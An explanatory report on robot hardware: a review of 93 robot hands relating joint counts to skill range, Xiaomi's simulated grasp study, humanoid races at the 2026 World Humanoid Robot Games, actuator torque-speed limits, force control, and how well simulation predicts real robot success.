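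## Ninety-three robot hands compared: joint counts and the range of skills

Robot hands with more joints tend to show a wider range of skills, but the link is only moderate. Fabisch and colleagues found this in *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*, which compares 93 hands from 125 papers published between 2019 and 2025. While the locked-joint experiment showed what extra joints added to one design, this review tests whether better specifications correlate with better results across many designs.

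### How the review counted skills

Fabisch and colleagues searched Google Scholar and IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, in May 2025. They kept papers that showed a hand or gripper with at least two fingers doing more than a simple pinch. They left out soft fingers and suction cups, although suction can work very well, as it did for the first winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge, a warehouse-picking contest.

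They then sorted each hand's skills into categories that the roboticist Aaron Dollar proposed. Examples include pushing a coin, rolling a ball on a table, turning a doorknob and writing. A hand's range of skills is the number of categories it covered across all the papers that used it, whether on a physical robot or in simulation.

The review measures the range of each hand's skills, not how reliably it performs them. A hand that turned one doorknob once gets the same credit as one that turned a hundred different doorknobs without failing, so the review can't show whether hands with more joints succeed more often.

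### What a correlation of 0.50 means

The review uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the hands. To calculate it, list the hands from fewest joints to most, then list them again from fewest skills to most, and compare each hand's two positions. The result is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When no hands tie, the formula is

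ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of hands and d is the difference between a hand's two positions.

Suppose there are five hands, and in order of joint count they come 3rd, 1st, 4th, 2nd and 5th for range of skills. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 10, so

ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.50

The hand with the most joints has the widest range here, but the hand with the fewest joints still beats two of the others.

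These are the review's results when each hand counts once:

| Count | Correlation with range of skills | 95% interval | Share of variation in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoF | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.64 | 25% |
| Fingers | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.61 | 19% |
| Actuators | 0.37 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 13% |
| Types of sensor | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.46 | 8% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Joint counts account for about a quarter of the variation in ranks.

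If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 means that in a random pair of the hands, the one with more joints will have the wider range of skills about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Joint count is therefore useful to somebody surveying the whole field, but weak grounds for choosing one hand over another.

The DoF figures in the review are totals, while the number of actuators is closer to the number of active DoF. Total DoF had the higher correlation, but the intervals for the two correlations overlap so much that the review doesn't show which count is the better predictor.

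The 30 hands whose fingers can move sideways also tended to have a wider range of skills than the other 63. If one hand is picked at random from each group, the hand with sideways movement has the wider range about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. This fits the locked-joint results, but hands with sideways joints usually have more joints overall, and the review did not separate the two effects.

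### Other explanations for the link

Much of the correlation could arise because researchers choose which robot hand to use. A laboratory that wants to study many kinds of manipulation will probably buy a hand with many joints, while one interested in a single movement may build a simple gripper for it. The complex hand would then appear in more categories even if the simple one could have done some of the same things. Control methods also differed between papers, so the review can't separate the effects of hardware and software the way RoboDojo did.

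The scoring rules probably favored complex hands too. Fabisch and colleagues credited a hand with supporting an object on its open palm, even without a demonstration, if its palm and fingers could form a flat surface. Most two-finger grippers can't do this. Since most hands had shown only a few skills, one extra category could have moved a hand up several places. They also credited every hand, without a demonstration, with resting and holding an object still, but this can't affect the correlation because it adds the same amount to every score.

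A similar scoring rule explains some of the link between touch and range of skills, because hands that had touch sensors and could wrap around a cylinder received credit for sliding along a handrail. Fabisch and colleagues doubt that their sensor correlations mean much, because few of the papers used touch for more than detecting contact.

Popular hands may also bias the result, because they appear in more papers and so have more chances to be credited with skills. Fabisch and colleagues tried to check for this by combining all the papers on each hand, but that still credits a popular hand with skills from more papers. Their other calculation is a better check because it treats each paper's use of a hand separately. It gives a correlation of 0.54 for DoF, so repeated appearances don't seem to explain the result.

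Some of the errors could make the correlation too low. Fabisch and colleagues argue that researchers test most hands on only a few of the things they can do, which hides real differences between them. A low correlation is plausible if researchers under-test simple and complex hands about equally. If they under-test simple hands more, the correlation would be too high instead.

### Moving an object within the hand

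The review also concludes that complex hands are no better than simple ones at in-hand manipulation, which means moving an object while holding it. Fabisch and colleagues counted how many of an object's six possible motions (three of position and three of rotation) each hand could control. They distinguished movements in which the fingers slide, roll or step along the object from those in which the fingers stay on the same points, as when a person writes with a pen.

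| Count | Correlation when contact points move (30–31 hands) | Correlation when contact points stay fixed (14–15 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| DoF | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.28 | 0.07 |

None of these six correlations is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the actuator result in the first column is close. Its p-value is 0.057 after correcting for 15 tests and about 0.03 without the correction.

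The correlation of 0.40 is also slightly higher than the correlation of 0.37 between actuators and range of skills, and the review treats the latter as a real relationship. The 0.37 is significant mainly because it comes from 89 hands instead of 30. If the true correlation were 0.40, a study of 30 hands would fail to reach significance about four times in ten, even without the correction. The review therefore includes too few hands to show whether extra motors help with in-hand manipulation.

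Individual simple hands that did well are better evidence for the conclusion. One gripper had two fingers and a single actuator, yet it controlled three of an object's motions by pushing the object against something fixed nearby, which served as an extra finger. The object then slid or turned between the gripper's jaws.

However, the gripper relies on the arm's motors to do the pushing, and the review's count leaves those out. The method also needs a firm surface within reach, so it would suit a robot at a workbench better than one holding a full cup in the middle of a room.

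Three other hands controlled all six motions with only four actuators each and didn't need a surface to push against. One had three fingers and the other two had four. Fabisch and colleagues attribute this to the arrangement of the fingers, such as two pairs facing each other, which is very unlike a human hand's. They also cite an experiment in which people rotated round objects further with two or three fingers than with more, because extra fingers can get in the way.

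These examples show that a hand can control an object fully with fewer than 20 motors, but not how far or how reliably it can move the object, because a small tilt counts as much as a complete turn in the review. Complex hands may also have been capable of more than researchers demonstrated, since most studies showed control of only one to three motions.

### Xiaomi's simulated factory grasps

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, compared joint counts more directly in a study of factory work published on 27 October 2026. According to 快科技's *小米公布21自由度仿生灵巧手* (2026), Xiaomi's engineers used video and motion capture to record workers carrying out 1,827 of the 2,579 standard procedures in 16 sections of a car factory. They measured how much the workers used each hand joint and which joints moved together.

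The engineers then tested simulated hands with different numbers of joints on digital copies of the factory's tools and parts. 凤凰网's *小米公布21自由度仿生手* (2026) reports that hands with 17 to 21 DoF achieved stable grasps at an average rate "15% to 38%" higher than hands with 6 to 15. The gains slowed markedly at 23 DoF and up. Xiaomi decided that 21 was the best number for its factory, according to 杨's *小米披露灵巧手最新进展* (2026).

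People performed the 1,827 factory jobs, and the robot hands attempted only simulated grasps. Driving a screw requires picking up the screwdriver securely, but that is the easier part of the job.

The size of the improvement is also unclear, because none of the three articles gives the simpler hands' success rate or specifies whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If the simpler hands succeeded 60% of the time, a relative increase of 15% to 38% would bring the rate to between 69% and 83%. An increase of 15 to 38 percentage points would bring it to between 75% and 98%. The relative reading is slightly more likely because the articles don't use the separate Chinese term for percentage points.

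Under either reading, a buyer couldn't tell whether a 21-DoF hand grasps much better than a 15-DoF one, because the lower group includes hands with 6 to 15 DoF, and the simplest of them might account for most of the gap. Xiaomi also had an interest in the result, because it presented the study together with its own new 21-DoF hand.

The slowing gains are easier to believe, because designers can add the most useful joints first. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) describes how one team did this using a standard list of human grasps. Apart from bending the fingers, the most common requirement was moving the thumb across the palm, which 22 grasps needed. Ten needed sideways movement of the index finger, and only four needed it of the little finger. The team left out the little finger's sideways joint to keep the hand simple.

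To find joints that a designer might combine, Xiaomi searched its recordings for pairs whose movements had a correlation above 0.8, according to Pei. For example, the joint nearest the fingertip tends to bend about a third as far as the joint before it, so one motor could drive both with little loss. This reasoning depends on the robot working as a person does. A robot that turned its wrist where a worker would use a finger might need different joints.

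Xiaomi's hand has 26 motors for 21 DoF, so its motor count overstates the number of ways it can move. Motors drive five of the DoF directly, and tendons move the other 16. A tendon can pull but can't push, so controlling n joints independently takes at least n + 1 tendons. If the 16 tendon-driven DoF are spread over five fingers, and each finger needs one extra tendon with its own motor, the hand needs 21 tendon motors plus the five direct ones. That total matches Xiaomi's 26, but the articles don't describe the layout in enough detail to confirm it.

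### Why the newest hands have 20 to 22 active DoF

Xiaomi's choice is typical of expensive new hands. Pei finds that makers' leading models are converging on about 20 to 22 active DoF, although hands on the market range from 6 to 42. The figures below come from Pei's survey, which collected them from makers and the press.

| Hand | Active DoF | Mass | Reported force or load | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
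| Wuji Hand | 20 | Under 600 g | About 15 N at a fingertip | About $16,000 |
| Linkerbot O30 | 20 | 740 g | 30 kg rated load | – |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | 21 | – | 70 N grip | – |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | 620 g | – | About $6,500 |
| DexRobot DexHand021 Pro | 22 | – | 50 N | – |

The joint counts of these hands differ by two at most, so they would be almost no help to a buyer choosing among them. The forces might be more useful, but they are hard to compare because the makers report different kinds of force.

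The convergence on about 20 DoF is weak evidence that this is the right number for general-purpose work, because makers could have reached it without testing alternatives, though Pei notes that expert opinion leans that way. The human hand has at least 20 DoF, four in each finger, so any company that copies it closely will end up near that figure. A company may also want a human-like hand so that it can train on recordings of people, or because its competitors sell one. Pei considers Xiaomi's study the most explicit evidence for the number. Fabisch and colleagues can't test whether gains stop beyond it, because none of their papers used a hand with more than 22 DoF.

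Some of the convergence may also come from inconsistent counting of degrees of freedom. *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025) lists the Apex hand with 21, of which only 16 are active.

Most commercial hands are much simpler than these leading models. In December 2025, *GR-Dexter Technical Report* said that they typically have six active DoF and that only a few products have more than twelve. Inspire reportedly shipped more than 10,000 of its six-motor hands that year. Market trackers estimated that all makers sold about 19,200 hands in China in the same year. Neither figure is audited. Pei expects both kinds to survive, with hands of 6 to 12 DoF used for fast industrial picking and hands of 20 to 22 DoF used for research, data collection and general-purpose humanoids.

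Simpler hands can be attractive on price, with a six-DoF model from Linkerbot costing about $930. Pei argues that durability, not the number of joints, is now the main obstacle to using robot hands at work. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. At that pace, a hand would reach its rated life in one to two months. It might last longer or fail sooner, depending on the weight of the objects and what the maker counted as a failure.

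## Robots that outrun people: what actuator and payload figures do tell us

Joint torque, motor power and mass limit how fast a robot can run and how high it can jump, whereas the number of joints in a hand is a weak guide to what the hand can do. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, robots beat the men's world-record times in three races. At the time, makers were still struggling to find factory work for humanoids.

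A Tiangong Ultra humanoid from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid) won each of the three races. The 2026 times and human records below come from Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), and the 2025 times from Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026).

| Race | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
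| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.6 s | 3 min 26 s |

The robots in these races ran without human steering. The rules in Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) required full autonomy in every track event except the 100 m and 400 m hurdles. Teams could use remote control in some other events at the Games. SBS's *Faster than Usain Bolt* reports that more than 40% of the 51 events required full autonomy.

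A robot also cleared 2.88 m in a standing high jump, according to Live Science, although Beijing Review gives 3.4 m. Both heights exceed the human record of 2.45 m, but that record was for a jump with a running start, so the events aren't comparable.

The track was a simple setting, but several of the robot sprinters, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers (Associated Press, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly*, 2026).

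According to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026), Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that his company's robots in car factories could do only simple assembly, worked less efficiently than people and needed retraining for each new task. About 18% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing, warehousing and logistics combined, while 34% went to entertainment.

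Athletic records can mislead because people judge robots by human standards, and almost anyone who can sprint can also fold a towel. Folding laundry is harder for robots than doing a backflip, but the computer scientist Karen Liu, quoted in *I robot battono i record ma non piegano i panni* (Glickman, 2026), says that most people think the backflip is harder.

### Why torque, power and mass matter on the track

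The link between hardware and performance is easiest to see in jumping. To raise its centre of mass by a height h after leaving the ground, a robot must take off at a speed of √(2gh), where g is 9.81 m/s². If its legs push with a constant force over a distance d, the average power they need per kilogram of robot is

P/m = g(h + d) × √(2gh) / 2d

To raise its centre of mass by 2 m after pushing through 0.5 m, a robot must leave the ground at 6.3 m/s. The push lasts about 0.16 seconds, so the legs must deliver roughly 150 watts per kilogram of the robot's mass. Unless the legs store energy in springs beforehand, software cannot make up for motors that deliver less. Halving the robot's mass helps as much as doubling the power of its motors.

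Running has similar requirements. The 100 m winner averaged 11.6 m/s. While a foot is on the ground, it has to move backwards relative to the body at about that speed, so a leg 0.9 m long would turn at the hip at roughly 13 radians per second, or about two full turns per second. The motors then have to stop the leg and swing it forward again. The difficulty depends on the mass of each part multiplied by the square of its distance from the hip, so moving a motor from 0.8 m below the hip to 0.4 m cuts its contribution to a quarter.

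X-Humanoid gave the 2026 Tiangong Ultra better joints, a lighter frame and a more streamlined body. Scott Walter, an analyst at the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the winning robots also had fewer joints in the arms, hips and ankles, and no wrists or hands. A buyer who ranked humanoids by joint count would have placed these robots below many slower ones. X-Humanoid also improved the software that controlled the robot's movements and tracked its position, so the faster times weren't due to hardware alone.

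Lifting depends on joint torque, as the earlier payload calculation showed, but a standing robot also has to keep its balance. If a 60 kg humanoid holds a 16 kg weight 0.4 m in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

16 × 0.4 / 76 ≈ 0.08 m

which could take it most of the way to the toes unless the robot leans back. The winner of the weightlifting lifted 16 kg in its demonstration, according to TVB News' *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games wraps up in Beijing* (2026). Another robot reportedly lost its balance during a lift and stumbled into the judges' table, as Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026) recounts. A payload figure for the arms wouldn't have warned its team about that.

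### Practising in simulation

Good motors are of little use without a policy to coordinate them, and running is one of the easier skills to train. Engineers used to write equations for each movement. They now usually train a neural network on a simulated copy of the robot, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains. For running, they mainly need to model a floor and the robot's own masses, joints and motors, which its maker can measure. Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything."

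Success on a track is also easy to score. A program can reward a simulated robot for moving forward and staying upright, and repeat this millions of times without breaking anything. The smaller Tiangong Omni, which won its own 400 m race, learned to run this way. Its engineers had planned a human-style arm swing, but in simulation it ended up running with its hands near its face. Joint endurance was part of the reason. Han Gang, a motion control specialist at X-Humanoid, told Global Times (*Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'*, 2026) that swinging the arms fast would heat the shoulder joints and use too much energy for the robot to last 400 m.

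Hardware also made this kind of training practical. Sangbae Kim, who pioneered springy, impact-resistant electric motors for legged robots at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that robots with conventional motors would break whenever a learned movement went slightly wrong.

Walter's view that locomotion is "mostly solved" seems too generous for robots outside a stadium. Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' humanoids could handle any stairs or doorway. Hurst said "not reliably", and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was fully solved either.

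### Holding a marker against a board

Handling objects often requires forces far below a robot's limits, and the right force changes whenever the contact changes. Kuindersma gives the example of a robot arm writing on a whiteboard, which has to press hard enough to leave a line without crushing the tip of the marker.

Roboticists have known how to do this for more than 40 years. They program the arm to behave as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to its target position. When the arm is still, the force on the board is

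F = k × x

where k is the stiffness of the spring and x is how far behind the surface the target lies. Suppose that the marker needs 2 N and that the robot misjudges the position of the board by 2 mm.

| Stiffness into the board | Target depth for 2 N | Force if the board is 2 mm closer | Force if the board is 2 mm further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 N/m | 0.4 mm | 12 N | No contact |
| 200 N/m | 10 mm | 2.4 N | 1.6 N |

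The stiff arm either presses six times too hard or misses the board, while the soft arm writes normally in both cases. But an arm that was soft in every direction would draw wobbly letters, so engineers make it soft when pressing into the board and stiff when moving along it. Both arms could have the same motors, reach and payload, and a stronger motor would not help the stiff arm.

This method works well when engineers know the robot, the surface and the task in advance. A general-purpose robot often doesn't know enough about the object. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot. To hold a can by friction between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

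N = mg / 2μ

where m is the can's mass and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a full can of 0.35 kg and a coefficient of 0.5, this is 3.4 N. If condensation lowers the coefficient to 0.2, it is 8.6 N. An empty 15 g can needs only about 0.15 N when dry, and a grip meant for a full, wet one might crush it. The weight is trivial for an arm with a 4 kg payload, but the robot has to work out how hard to squeeze. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. A simulator has the same problem, because somebody has to choose those values for every object.

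Robots often limit contact forces by moving slowly. When an arm with effective mass m hits a surface of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is roughly v√(mk). With 2 kg and 10,000 N/m, that is about 71 N at 0.5 m/s and 7 N at 0.05 m/s. Quanta Magazine reports that Atlas moves very slowly while grasping car parts but glides when it is touching only the floor. The top arm speed on a specification sheet is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a robot can work with its hands.

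In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange, most of which an eight-year-old could do. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within four months. According to Understanding AI, its robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. Policies have improved since then, but these results still contrast sharply with a robot's ability to outrun any human.

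### Why a peak figure is weak evidence of strength

Torque and power matter for many jobs, but makers often publish only the peak value of each. Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, argues that such figures can't show that a robot is as strong as a person. A joint might reach its peak torque only when it is barely moving and its top speed only when nothing resists it.

Sunbeam's alternative starts by defining an operating band for each joint and task. The band is the set of combinations of angle and speed at which a person's joint does positive mechanical work, meaning it pushes in the direction it is moving. When people walk, for example, the ankle does most of this work while pointing the toes down by 0–25° and turning at 8–12 radians per second. The reference body is a 75 kg man, 1.75 m tall.

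The framework then checks whether the robot's joint can match human torque and power at the same angle and speed, a requirement Sunbeam calls a Human-Equivalence Envelope. Coverage is weighted by how much work people do at each point, so a robot that matched a person at points accounting for 70% of the work would have a coverage of about 0.7. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed, so the hard part is producing enough torque at the required speed.

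To see why this matters, take an ankle that must produce 30 newton-metres (N·m) at 10 radians per second, which is 300 watts. These numbers are illustrative, as are the two joints below, which use the same motor with different gears. For a simple electric motor, the available torque falls steadily from its maximum at standstill to zero at top speed:

T(ω) = T₀ × (1 − ω/ω₀)

| | High gear ratio | Gear ratio one-third lower |
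|---|---|---|
| Peak torque, at standstill (T₀) | 120 N·m | 80 N·m |
| Top speed, with no load (ω₀) | 12 rad/s | 18 rad/s |
| Peak power | 360 W | 360 W |
| Torque at 10 rad/s | 20 N·m | 36 N·m |
| Torque at 2 rad/s | 100 N·m | 71 N·m |

The joint with the high gear ratio exceeds the requirements for peak torque, top speed and peak power but still can't do the job, while the joint with the lower ratio can, with a third less peak torque. For slow, heavy work, such as supporting a bent knee on stairs, the high-ratio joint is better. A high ratio also makes a joint harder to move by pushing on it, because the motor's apparent inertia at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, and this makes gentle contact more difficult.

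Sunbeam's overall score also covers the joint's range of motion, whether it can turn about the necessary axes, how quickly its torque can follow a changing command, its efficiency, and how long it can work before it gets too hot. A person would score 1.0. To prevent makers from relying on short bursts, the torque measurements start after a warm-up, and the joint's temperature may rise by no more than 0.5 °C per second. That limit still allows a rise of nearly 30 °C in a minute, so the separate endurance test is needed.

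Overheating limits how long some humanoids can work. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI, said that a year or two ago Unitree's G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before needing 30 to 60 minutes to cool. So it could work at most a seventh of the time. Unitree has since improved this to 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest, or a third to three-fifths of the time. A buyer planning an eight-hour shift would need to know that ratio as well as the payload and battery life.

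Sunbeam demonstrated the score on a synthetic robot, not a physical one, so the example doesn't show whether robots with higher scores do more useful work. The method also suits legs better than hands. Fingers and toes account for 68 of the 110 degrees of freedom in Sunbeam's model of the body, but the worked examples focus on larger joints. Weighting by mechanical work could undervalue careful holding, since a hand does no mechanical work on a glass it holds still.

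### When a payload limit rules a task out

A firefighting event at the Games showed how a payload figure can be useful. Robots had 30 minutes to identify hazardous materials, close valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher designed for people. A member of AGIBOT's team told Yang that the extinguisher weighed far more than most humanoid grippers can hold. Comparing the two figures beforehand would have shown that an ordinary grip was likely to fail.

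AGIBOT's team attached a hook to the robot's wrist so that the extinguisher's weight passed into the body without loading the gripper. The robot then completed the course. The gripper's limit had ruled out only one way of carrying the extinguisher. A payload, reach or torque limit rules out a task only if it applies to every practical way of doing it.

Enough strength did not guarantee success either. Only three of 12 teams finished on one day of the event, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills Inside a Real Beijing Fire* (2026). A robot from the Tiangong team completed one of the three stages, and the team's representative described errors in recognising objects and planning movements. UniX AI's robot finished only because its engineers had allowed it up to three tries at lining up with the extinguisher. Being able to try again may have helped it more than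 a few extra kilograms of payload would have.

### Whether missing touch is a hardware limit

Some engineers argue that robots' weak sense of force and touch is a hardware limit. If they are right, the policy is only partly to blame for a crushed can or a missed plug. Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that a useful autonomous humanoid can't rely on position control alone, though he added that some useful tasks don't need force control. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people feel the resistance when they open a bottle, which most humanoids can't do.

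A robot can estimate force without a dedicated sensor. In some electric motors with low gear ratios, the current is nearly proportional to the torque, so the controller can calculate how hard the joint is pushing. The estimate is less precise at the fingertips. If the torque estimate at the shoulder is off by 0.5 N·m and the hand is 0.7 m away, the estimated force at the hand could be off by about 0.7 N, which is a third of what the marker needs and several times what the empty can needs. The estimate also can't show which finger is touching the object or whether the object has begun to slip.

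Kuindersma noted that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a policy would need to learn force control. So a company that fitted touch sensors to its robot would probably have to collect new data with them before its policy improved much.

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, disagrees with those who blame the hardware. He told Quanta Magazine that existing robots are "incredibly capable" when a person operates them, and that they mainly need more intelligent control. RoboDojo's perfect score for human operators supports his view. But a policy may need force readings even for tasks that an expert operator can do without them, so hardware could still limit a robot that performs well under human control.

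Specification sheets currently give buyers little help with this question. R-noid's sheet lists cameras, lidar and ultrasonic sensors, all of which work without contact. Even an entry for "force sensors" would be hard to use unless the maker also stated where they were, the smallest force they could detect and how quickly the controller could respond.

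## Simulated robots with the right specifications: how well simulation predicts real success

A physics simulator needs a more complete description of a robot than a specification sheet provides. Engineers enter the mass and shape of every part, the range of every joint and the torque limit of every motor, and the program calculates how the robot moves. If these figures were enough to predict performance, a policy would succeed about as often on the simulated robot as on the physical one. In recent paired tests, the two success rates often differed by 10 to 30 percentage points, and on one task by 70. Simulation has been much better at identifying the best of several policies.

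### What the robot's figures leave out

Suppose a policy tells an arm to move 10 cm to the left, close its gripper on a mug and lift it. A basic simulation carries this out almost exactly, but a physical arm does not.

The camera image is slightly out of date when it reaches the policy, and the motors take time to respond. If the total delay is 0.1 seconds and the arm is moving at 0.2 m/s, the hand will be 2 cm past its position in the image by the time the motors respond.

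Each motor also has to overcome friction in its gears. A small command may not move the joint until enough torque builds up to free it, and then the joint jumps. Gears have backlash too, a slight looseness between the teeth, so a motor that reverses direction turns a little before the joint follows. With 0.3° of backlash at the shoulder, a hand 0.7 m away can be off by almost 4 mm.

Belts, tendons, plastic links and rubber fingertips bend or stretch under load, so the hand may not be where the joint sensors indicate. The sensors also have errors. If a knock turns a camera by 1°, an object 0.8 m away appears to shift by 14 mm.

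A policy can correct many of these errors as the hand approaches the mug. Once the hand touches the mug, there is less time to correct them, because the mug can slip or tip over in a fraction of a second. What happens depends on the shape, stiffness and friction of both surfaces, and even a complete description of the robot would not include those values for the mug. Simulators can represent most of these effects, but someone has to measure or guess the values.

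### Adding the missing forces to one finger

Modelling some of the missing properties can make a simulation much more accurate. In *Tendon Force Modeling for Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Yuryev and Hughes (2026) did this for a robot finger with two linked joints. One small motor pulls a tendon to close the finger, and springs reopen it.

Motors of this kind accept position commands but don't accurately report the force they apply. A simple simulation estimates the force from how far the motor is from its target:

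F = P × (θ_target − θ)

where θ is the motor's angle and P is a constant, in this case 4.2 newtons per radian. The formula ignores friction, slack in the tendon, delay and flexible parts. The researchers therefore put a force sensor in line with the tendon and recorded about 36 minutes of movement. They then trained a neural network to predict the force from the previous 1.5 seconds of motor commands, positions and speeds. It needs this history partly because friction makes the force depend on which way the motor has been turning.

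In simulations of the finger opening and closing, the formula gave a typical fingertip error of 14.58 mm compared with the real movement. The network reduced this by 41%, to 8.61 mm. On the physical finger, a controller trained in the simulation with the formula had a typical error of 24 mm and let the finger spring fully open when it should have opened gradually. A controller trained in the simulation with the network had an error of 12 mm.

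The motor, tendon and finger were the same throughout, so their specifications can't explain the improvement. But 12 mm is still a large error for a fingertip, and the test used one finger following a target, not a whole hand holding an object. When somebody pushed on the moving finger, the network's force error was 2.1 N, about the total force needed to write with a marker in the earlier example.

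### X2Real: eight tasks on real and simulated arms

*X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes a broader attempt to make simulated results match real ones. Its benchmark has 44 simulated tasks, ranging from putting fruit in a basket to plugging in a charger and solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It includes a single Franka arm, two models of two-armed robot and a wheeled robot.

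The engineers matched the simulated arms to the physical ones by recording real movements and replaying the same commands in simulation. They adjusted two control settings, one for how strongly the joints correct position errors and one for how much they damp movement, until the simulated hand followed the real hand's path to within millimetres. They did not fit friction or damping inside the joints, and they suggest that force measurements could improve the simulation of contact.

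They then tested one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, on eight tasks in both settings. They had trained it for these tasks on real demonstrations only. The table gives the correlation between its real and simulated scores, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line.

| Tasks | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of progress scores |
|---|---|---|
| Five general tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour | 0.96 | 0.99 |
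| All eight, including three that need precision | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The company's headline correlation of 0.84 uses scores that give credit for unfinished tasks. When unfinished tasks get no credit, the correlation is 0.74, so simulated success accounts for only about 55% of the variation in real success. Both figures are uncertain because they come from just eight tasks. A standard 95% interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.97.

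The largest known mismatch came from a task in which two arms put a pair of glasses on a shelf. The policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. In simulation, a poor placement could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy had not been trained to recover from that. The simulated arms could evidently do the task, because another policy, trained on simulated demonstrations, succeeded in 95% of attempts in a familiar scene.

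A robot can also behave differently in simulation and reality even when its success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot usually picked up the spoon on its first try, but the simulated robot needed about ten tries in the example that X Square Robot describes. That difference would matter to a customer paying for the robot's time.

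Because only one policy was tested, the correlation shows how well simulation predicted which tasks were harder, not which policies were better. X Square Robot chose Wall-OSS-0.5 because it had done best on ManipArena, a set of real-robot tests. In the full simulated benchmark, after training on simulated demonstrations, it came last of four policies. This is weak evidence that simulation may rank policies badly, since the tasks, training and competitors may all have differed.

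The four policies' results also show that a simulated robot's body alone determines little about its success. On the same two-armed robot and with the same demonstrations, their success rates in familiar conditions ranged from 4.1% to 53.9%. On three tasks with the wheeled robot, new backgrounds and table surfaces cut the best policy's success rate from 58% to 5%, although the objects and placement rules stayed the same.

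### Getting the order right and the success rate wrong

Suppose three policies complete 60%, 50% and 20% of real attempts, and 90%, 80% and 50% of simulated ones. Every simulated success rate is 30 points too high, but the simulation still ranks the policies correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real rates is 1 because a constant difference doesn't affect it. A buyer could use this simulation to choose a policy, but not to decide whether that policy was reliable enough to use.

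Researchers often measure ranking errors with mean maximum rank violation. As *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it, each policy's value is the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that simulation places in the wrong order relative to it, or 0 if there is no such policy. These values are then averaged over all policies. If simulation swapped the 60% and 50% policies above, the three values would be 10, 10 and 0 points, which average 6.7. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real scores therefore raises the average only slightly.

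The measure comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project that ran policies trained on real data in simulated copies of real scenes and showed that simulation could rank them by real performance. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites a later study under other conditions, with five policies and 1,115 real attempts, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one.

Hickok's own study is a cleaner test of ranking than X2Real's. It uses the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm with six motors and about $120–150 worth of parts. None of the five controllers had trained on data from the physical set-up. Each ran unchanged in simulation and on the real arm, from the same 45 starting layouts of objects. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others.

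| Controller | Simulated success | Real success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, using Galaxea 0.5 to grasp | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

Simulation ranked the five models in the same order as the real tests. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly only once in 120 times, although π0.5 and MolmoAct2 were only one real success apart. Simulation predicted the success rates much less accurately, and no single correction would fix them. Subtracting the average gap of 21 percentage points from the simulated rates would predict 35% for GR00T N1.7, which achieved 24%, and 4% for MolmoAct2, which achieved 16%.

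Some of the gap between simulated and real success came from errors in modeling the bin and the objects, which even perfect specifications for the arm would not have revealed. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Hickok had also made many of the larger objects smaller in simulation than the real ones.

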